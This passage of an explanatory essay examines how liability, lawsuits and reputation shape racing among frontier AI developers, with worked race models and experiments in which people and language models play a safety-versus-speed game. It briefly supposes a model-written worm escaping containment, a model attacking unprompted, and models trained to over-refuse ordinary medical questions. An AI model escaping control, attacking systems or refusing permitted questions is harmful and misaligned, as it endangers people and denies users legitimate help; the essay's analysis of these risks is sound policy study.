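# How legal exposure shapes competition among frontier AI developers

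## What legal exposure is and how it reaches AI developers

Legal exposure is what a company can expect to lose through damages, penalties, settlements, court orders, legal costs and the forced disclosure of its records. It has become serious for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Authors have sued over the books in training data, and families have sued over the deaths of people who had been talking to chatbots. American states are passing and enforcing their own AI laws, and antitrust law limits what the companies may agree to among themselves.

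The same companies are racing one another. Each developer's speed and care depend on what it expects its rivals to do, a pattern called race dynamics. Legal exposure affects the race by making risky conduct more expensive for the firm that engages in it. It also links rivals' legal positions, because courts often judge one company's care against what its competitors did. A developer's abstention, meaning its choice not to use a practice that would help it compete and that rivals use or could use, can therefore change the legal position of companies that did not abstain. The strength of these effects depends on the liability regime, the legal rules that determine who pays for a harm and under what conditions.

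### The main grounds for a claim

In the United States, most claims for injury come under tort law, which is largely made by judges and differs from state to state. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law applies to AI without a new statute. Everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, and a company that causes harm by breaching that duty is liable for negligence. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines. The developer's liability would depend on whether its containment met the standard of care, the level of precaution a court treats as reasonable.

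The duty of care in negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Even if the developer was careless, the customer would usually have no negligence claim, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

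Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that sell or distribute defective products. Many courts take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute writes for judges. According to the passage reproduced in Open Casebook, a product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. A chatbot that keeps discussing methods of suicide with a distressed user might have a design defect if its maker could feasibly have built it to stop. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a risk. For example, a developer might know that its safeguards weaken in very long conversations and not disclose it.

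Product liability is strict for manufacturing faults, but design claims are closer to negligence. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that the 1998 Restatement moved design claims to a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness.

It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a product at all. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought that courts most often did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot built on a large language model is a product, in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. Some appeal courts have taken the same view of other software. Even if that view spreads, Ramakrishnan notes, product liability applies only to things that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover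 a model stolen from a developer's servers, or one that causes damage while the developer is using it internally, but negligence would.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not they took reasonable care. Courts impose it on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. If courts added frontier AI to the list, a developer would have to pay for the harm from a cyberattack that its model launched unprompted, no matter how well the developer had guarded against it. For now, according to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

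Statutes can also create exposure through statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law for each violation and owed without proof of actual loss. Under American copyright law, for example, a developer that copied a million books without the right to do so could owe a separate sum for each book. A 2026 Florida bill proposed letting minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. Total damages grow with the number of works or users involved, and both numbers are large for frontier developers.

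Consumer-protection law bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A company that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests showed otherwise would be an obvious target. In the Florida case, the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, alleged deceptive trade practices alongside negligence and product liability (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). Finally, a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The court might order a developer to withdraw a model or delete a dataset. The months lost as a result may matter more to a company racing its competitors than a payment would.

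Software companies have long used their terms of service to disclaim liability. Hyperdimensional describes these disclaimers as still largely effective, though with some weaknesses. They may bar some claims by customers who accept the terms, but they don't bind third parties. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital network, the network's owner has not accepted the terms, and the developer's duty of care toward that owner does not come from a contract.

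### What a company can expect to pay

A developer choosing its precautions does not know whether it will lose a case. Economists therefore work with expected liability, which is the probability that a court holds the company liable multiplied by the sum it would then have to pay. With a harm of $400 million and a 10% chance of liability, the expected liability is $40 million, and a company that could pay in full would have reason to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

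If the company has assets of only 60, it can pay at most 60, so its expected cost is 10% of that, or 6. Its expected liability is *p* × min(*D*, *A*), where *p* is the probability of liability, *D* the damages and *A* the assets. A precaution that cost 20 and removed the whole risk would avert an expected loss of 40 but leave the company 14 worse off. A precaution that cut the harm from 400 to 100 would be worth nothing to the company, since both sums exceed its assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

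Large developers can pay damages for one wrongful death, or for many. The limit on what a company can pay matters for them in catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in these cases, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence. In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and three safety programmes are available at different prices. The table works through his figures for strict liability, under which the company would have to pay everything it has after a catastrophe, however careful it had been.

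| Safety programme | Cost ($m) | Risk that remains | Firm's expected liability ($m) | Firm's total ($m) | Society's total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability the firm buys only the basic programme, because 60 is its lowest total. Under a negligence rule where the court treats the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm upgrades, because it can spend 50 and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan is right about this case. If the court instead requires the comprehensive programme, which is the best of the four for society, complying costs 200, and the firm does better to keep the basic programme and risk ruin. With $5 billion to lose and a 2% chance of losing it, no liability rule will make the firm spend more than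 $100 million on care. Negligence therefore gets more precaution from a judgment-proof company than strict liability does, but on these numbers not enough. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that harms on this scale need regulation in advance.

Managers may respond even less than the arithmetic implies. Hyperdimensional holds that they tend to set extreme risks aside, partly because nobody has good estimates of them. Delay weakens the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, while developers replace their models within months.

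A legal claim large enough to bankrupt a developer can also make it speed up. Suppose the developer has already caused the harm, but the case hasn't been decided. It has little left to lose from a second accident, and a big enough commercial success might earn it enough to survive the first. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection and thinks racing faster could be in the interest of a developer in financial distress. No example from the AI industry supports this yet, but it is the clearest way liability could speed up the race instead of slowing it.

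Legal exposure also affects large and small developers differently. An early start-up with few assets is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to pay a large damages award, and this gives it an advantage over a large company that would have to pay in full. Legal and compliance costs favour the large company, because they are much the same whatever the size of the firm. AI Frontiers makes this complaint about the spread of differing state laws. Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for one technology entrench incumbents, while general tort law can deal with new machines as it stands.

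### When a rival takes more care

Courts determine the standard of care partly from what other companies in the industry do, since no rulebook defines it. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following those customs helps a defendant, but under the classic authority, a case about tugboats, it does not guarantee that the defendant will avoid liability.

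In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. With working radio receivers, the tugs would have received a weather report in time to take shelter. Judge Learned Hand's appeal opinion, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), upheld the trial judge's finding that the tugs were unseaworthy because they lacked such receivers. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios; the rest relied on whatever their crews brought aboard. In a passage reproduced in Jim Whitney's case brief for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand answered that where some had thought the device necessary, they were right "and the others too slack". He wrote that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

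So one careful competitor was enough to count against the rest. But the decision does not require companies to adopt every precaution a rival takes, since radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the danger was plain. A California jury instruction in an opinion on Justia states the general rule more mildly: custom is relevant to whether someone took ordinary care but is "not necessarily controlling".

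A rival's product can also serve as evidence in a design-defect claim, where the injured person has to point to a reasonable alternative. *Kim v. Toyota* concerned a 2005 pickup truck that lacked electronic stability control as standard. The jury heard that no manufacturer then fitted the device as standard on pickups, and it found no defect, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Had one competitor done so, Toyota would have lost its best evidence and the Kims could have shown the jury a working example. In 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled on when jurors may hear such evidence. According to another law firm, Severson & Werson, a company may not use industry custom to prove that it acted reasonably, since all manufacturers may be lagging, but the custom can bear on whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

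The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who dies by suicide using information from a model whose developer had not installed readily available monitoring for signs of distress. Several developers now run safeguards of that sort. A family suing a developer without them could cite them as proof that the precaution exists and that a company can adopt it and stay in business. A developer's decision not to offer a feature can also serve as evidence. If one developer refuses to offer romantic role-play to teenagers and still keeps its customers, a rival will find it harder to convince a jury that it had no commercial alternative.

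A developer's public warnings can also increase its rivals' legal exposure. Companies are usually not liable for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when frontier developers publicly acknowledge that criminals could misuse their models, courts can more easily find such misuse foreseeable, and even a competitor that has kept quiet would struggle to argue otherwise.

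This pressure is limited because somebody must first suffer harm and sue, and must then show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. The defendant can reply that its product serves different users, or that the safeguard would have ruined the product. A competitor's precautions also matter only where liability depends on care, since under true strict liability the defendant pays however careful it was. The comparison doesn't always encourage safety either. If every developer drops a precaution, each can describe its absence as normal, and only a judge or jury willing to find the whole industry careless will hold them to a higher standard. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could strengthen this pressure by penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used.

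### The dispute over negligence and strict liability

Scholars of AI liability disagree mainly about whether developers should be liable for harm even when they took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues by analogy that they should be, a rule known as strict liability. If a neighbour's blasting or pet tiger injures you, the neighbour must pay however careful he was, because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous even when done carefully. Weil puts frontier AI in the same class. In an online exchange about applying the legal test, he says that training such models is clearly not in common usage, given the computing power it takes, so the remaining question is whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care.

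Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make a developer bear all of the costs of a general-purpose model but receive only part of the gains, because it cannot charge for the wide benefits the model brings to other people. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would therefore withhold useful things, he argues. For example, if it had to pay whenever a user turned an answer about safe doses of a common medicine to self-harm, it would train its model to refuse such questions far too often, which it would not do if it had to pay only when answering was unjustified. He adds that courts have generally applied this form of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The claim that the activity is uncommon will also weaken as more companies build powerful models.

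Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about which AI failures negligence law can cover. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil believes that some failures arise from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. He also says he has found no AI developer defending a case by arguing that its model's conduct was unpreventable. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's view seems the safer forecast of what American judges will do without new legislation. But it does not answer Weil's moral point, because under negligence law the victim of a careful developer still bears the loss.

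### Europe

The European Union introduced strict liability for defective products in 1985. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends it to software, including AI systems. Member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

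In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims that depend on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so those claims remain under the separate laws of the member states. The product rules, by contrast, apply to every developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. They are therefore close to a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, and an American company gains no advantage over a European or Chinese one by ignoring them.

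### Reputation

Reputational harm is what a company loses because customers, staff, investors or officials think worse of it. It requires no court order or proof, so it can begin on the day a complaint becomes public, years before any judgment. A rival may also gain some of what the company loses, which is not true of damages.

Lawsuits damage companies' reputations by bringing out information. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to investigate a company's testing, internal warnings and trade-offs, and much of that may end up in the press. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick's 2019 book on class actions, which says a number of empirical studies have found that the risk to reputation from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. The works behind that claim date from 1983 and 1993 and deal with corporate offenders in other industries, so it is only a reasonable guess that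 the same is true of AI developers.

Bad publicity can also raise a company's legal costs by prompting other injured people to sue and giving a state attorney general a reason to investigate. Jurors who think a company behaved outrageously can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Haste is especially damaging in front of a jury. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week so that it could launch a model one day before a Google release. OpenAI denies carelessness and says it tested the model thoroughly. If a jury accepted an allegation like this, the company's effort to beat a competitor would be part of the proof of fault.

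A company can also protect itself by knowing less about the dangers of its models. Test results that reveal a danger may show diligence, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also use them as evidence that the company knew. Ramakrishnan considers this the most troubling effect of tort law on AI, because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. The same incentive can influence how a company releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have logs showing that an attacker used it. If the company instead lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), victims will often be unable to prove which model did the damage, which makes this riskier form of release harder to sue over.

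## What models of an AI race say about liability and restraint

Suppose two developers sell competing products, and each must decide whether to adopt a practice that wins customers but risks lawsuits, such as training on pirated books. If both or neither adopt it, they earn 50 each. If only one adopts it, that firm earns 65 and the other 35. A firm that adopts the practice also bears an expected liability *L*. The table gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

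| | B abstains | B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 50, 50 | 35, 65 − *L* |
| A uses it | 65 − *L*, 35 | 50 − *L*, 50 − *L* |

The practice brings A an extra 15 whatever B does, so using it pays only when *L* is below 15. If *L* is 10 for both firms, both use it and each ends up with 40. Legal exposure of that size costs both firms money without changing what they do, and both would prefer a common rule against the practice. If *L* is 20 for both, both abstain, keep their 50 and pay no damages.

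Now suppose *L* is 20 for A but only 5 for B, perhaps because B is judgment-proof or its victims would have trouble suing it. B uses the practice and gets 60, while A abstains and gets 35, having lost 15 in sales to B. A common rule would give A its 15 back and cost B 10, so A has a reason to lobby for one and B has a reason to resist.

B's exposure may rise above 5, because A's restraint can count against B in court. If B has a 5% chance of losing and owing 100, A's abstention would have to raise that chance above 15% before B stopped. A smaller increase would leave A worse off without changing B's conduct.

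### A catastrophe that every competitor would suffer

In the two-firm example, only the firm that uses the practice bears the consequences, but a large enough AI disaster would also ruin careful firms. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that later writers on AI races usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

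How far the teams cut safety depends on how many there are and how much each minds losing, which the model calls enmity. When teams don't know anyone's capability, skill and corner-cutting matter about equally, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, the two teams take every precaution.

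This model has no courts, but liability is easy to add. Suppose the team that causes a disaster must pay a fine worth half the value of success, and can pay it. The two teams' safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. The fine works because the losing team doesn't share it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later moment, when two players could each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the Leader and the other is the Follower. Deployment costs *I*, and with probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the Follower gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

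- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player that expects its rival to deploy compares these two lines. The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both, so it cancels out. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the decision to go first, which depends only on the prize and the cost of deploying.

Tan derives three thresholds for *V* from this. Leading beats following once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). Deployment covers the Leader's own expected losses once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Because a catastrophe hits both players, deployment is worthwhile for them together only if *V* exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π. With *I* = 10, *D* = 100, *S* = 0 and an 80% chance of safety (π = 0.8), the thresholds are 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5.

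Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. If *V* is 30, the Leader expects to lose 6, but the Follower expects to lose 20, so each player would rather be the one to deploy. Raising *D* to 1,000 widens the region to between 12.5 and 262.5. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

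The result assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both players hold back when *V* is 30, each gets zero, which is better than losing 6. Tan acknowledges a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. He replies that his model starts with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Those assumptions fit a panic in the last days before deployment, but they fit the years before less well, when the firms can still watch and respond to one another. Tan's players are also formally states, from which no court could collect damages the way it can from a company, though he applies the argument to companies as well.

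### What liability changes in Tan's model

A charge *C* that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system changes the threshold for going first, because the Follower never pays it. The threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − π)*C*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π), so any increase in *C* delays deployment. Tan proposes setting *C* at 2*D* because the Leader would then face both players' losses.

A charge of 2*D* raises the first threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for the two players jointly, but Tan's explanation is slightly off. His equation adds the charge to the Leader's own loss in the catastrophe, so the Leader faces a loss of 300, not 200, while the Follower still faces 100. The decision to go first depends on the difference between these losses, which is 200. If the charge replaced the Leader's own loss, 2*D* would raise the threshold only to 37.5, and it would take 3*D* to reach 62.5.

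Tan also claims that a charge of 2*D* eliminates the suicide region, but by his own definition the charge only moves it up. The Leader's break-even point rises too, from 37.5 to 87.5, so the region is still 25 wide. The move is still useful, because above 62.5 deployment is worthwhile for the two players together, and the Leader loses money only because of the charge.

| Rule | Going first beats following above | Leader breaks even at | Worthwhile for both players above |
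|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Charge of 100 (*D*) | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Charge of 200 (2*D*) | 62.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Follower gets 40% of the prize | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The last row shows Tan's other remedy, an agreement to share the winnings. This removes the reason to hurry, so with these numbers it eliminates the region completely, which no charge can do.

Tan's equation also differs from the mechanism he describes. Under the mechanism, a developer would post money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything later went wrong. In the equation, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance. If the forfeit were certain, it would have to be only 40 to raise the threshold to 62.5. Posting the money first matters because nobody could collect it after a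 true catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and he expects the scheme to work best for severe disasters that people survive.

A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, because it believes its launch would replace a more dangerous one. Tan calls this the saviour premium and calculates it as *D* × (π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>), where *D* is the size of the catastrophe. If *D* is 100 and a firm gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 70%, the premium is 10, which cancels the whole downside of deploying. The firm would then go first however small the prize. Because the premium grows with *D*, a bigger catastrophe strengthens the incentive to go first when it should weaken it. Tan cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

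Liability deters such a firm less. With a charge of 200 and the same beliefs, it deploys at 50 instead of 62.5. A firm that overrates its own safety also expects to pay the charge less often, so the most overconfident developers are the hardest to deter with liability. A fee for skipping certification would avoid part of that problem because it doesn't depend on the firm's own estimate of the danger.

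### Restraint between firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

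The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, holding to the pace of safety is an equilibrium and racing is not, because if both firms raced, at least one would gain by slowing down. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so firms in identical circumstances might race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. The result is very different from Tan's because a firm that pauses here can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

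Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Slowing down to keep pace with safety then lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points, so joint restraint benefits the firms only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least about 5% a year. Even then, they may not sustain it, because each is tempted to pull ahead. Restraint is easier when safety research advances faster and when firms are more patient.

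Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. They note that firms would race in fewer circumstances if they also counted some of society's losses. Liability is one way to make firms count those losses, as long as they expect to be able to pay the damages.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide what its internal models can do until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that in most of their cases teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But each team in their model chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to choose less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm gains less from a sprint its rival can see. Real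 developers make these choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems better for judging disclosure rules. Records made public through lawsuits would help less, because they usually appear long after the AI model they describe.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a lab that goes slowly knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out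 all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it.

In the model, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that maximises their joint profit, the research share falls to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe drops to 6%. Progress continues even with such a small share because each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

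To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the period, before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must remove 0.25 points, just enough to offset getting the profits a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry, which Gan calls the hazard externality, so the 0.25 becomes 0.75. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, because a month's delay also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize.

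In Gan's model, two forces raise the risk of catastrophe, the contest and the hazard externality, and the share each explains depends on which he removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. Because the forces multiply each other, the 91% figure alone exaggerates the importance of the prize.

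The 33% figure is the most useful for judging liability, although Gan doesn't present it that way. It describes labs that still compete for the prize but bear the full cost of the danger their own research creates for the industry, as they would under a perfectly set liability rule. On these numbers, such a rule would cut the risk by more than half but still leave it several times higher than under a common rule. The model leaves out harm to the public, so a rule that also charged labs for that harm would slow them further.

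Gan also tests what happens when one lab slows down alone and its two rivals respond as they like.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all labs use that share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One lab's near-total restraint therefore lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, only about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same restraint binds every lab. The rivals slow down a little in response, but only because the prize is large compared with what the labs own regardless of who wins. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown by one lab.

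The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because many of the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and he sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. He also assumes the discount rate and that the prize is 50% of the industry's value. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and the 69 months is a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If that chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed research share.

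Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still set its own research share and gains as much as before from going faster. More safety work could still reduce the danger. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, but the risk would still fall from 75% to 54%. That is a bigger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping, though a fivefold increase in safety research is a lot to expect from audits.

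The number of competitors also affects the risk. In Gan's model, two labs take about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Legal costs that drove out small companies would therefore make the race safer in these models. The models leave out most of what customers lose when competition weakens.

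### When a weak safety rule lowers safety

A legal duty can also reduce safety if it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which a developer builds a general model and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. Both invest in safety, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its safety investment, so splitting the work is cheapest.

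In a worked example from Laufer and colleagues, a developer and a specialist split revenue equally. Without regulation, their product reaches a safety level of 0.5, of which the developer contributes 0.25. When a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. The developer now contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist must meet the minimum anyway. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist provides all the safety for almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some minimum slightly below the unregulated level always has this effect, as long as both firms get part of the revenue.

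Rules for both firms can have the opposite result. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, and the same equal split, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm already wanted the other to invest more but could not enforce a promise to do so, and the legal minimums make that investment mandatory.

The two firms in this model are partners, so it doesn't show that weak rules make rival labs less careful. It is more relevant to whom victims can sue. If courts held only the company that runs a chatbot liable, and not the developer of the underlying AI model, the developer could leave more of the safety work to its customers. The problem disappears when the required minimum is at or above the level of safety the firms would have chosen anyway.

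### Races played by people and by language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people compete for money in an online race. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

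Players who chose Unsafe risked losing everything, including their points from earlier rounds. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which made it a little like a penalty that courts impose only on the market leader. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 with the 10% maximum, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%.

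Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which they added later, did differ from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In a figure caption, they report more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the discussion and the regression estimates point to less, as one would expect from the payoffs.

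Rivals' behaviour had a clearer effect. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but that estimate is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

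If developers behave like these players, one firm's risky move will provoke a rival to take risks too, and a somewhat larger penalty may do little to stop them. But the participants were members of the public playing a short game, with no lawyers, shareholders or victims. The loser of the race never faced the penalty, whereas a real company can be sued whether or not it is winning. The experiment did not test liability, which Fernández Domingos and Han list among topics for future work.

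Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models, five of them small, cheap versions. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Most models kept to a narrow set of patterns, while the people showed all eleven that the analysis identified.

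The models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for each move raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52% to 61%. In another test, its choices varied with the story around the game only when the letter P, rather than Q, stood for Safe.

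Results also varied in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Pham and colleagues call the findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested, so the results can't be used to predict how a company would respond to a lawsuit.

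## Pirated books: the Anthropic settlement and its rivals' cases

Training on pirated books is unusually well documented because authors and publishers have sued most of the large American developers, and the cases have made public what staff wrote while collecting training data. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate websites. Meta and OpenAI are still fighting their cases.

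### How developers got their books

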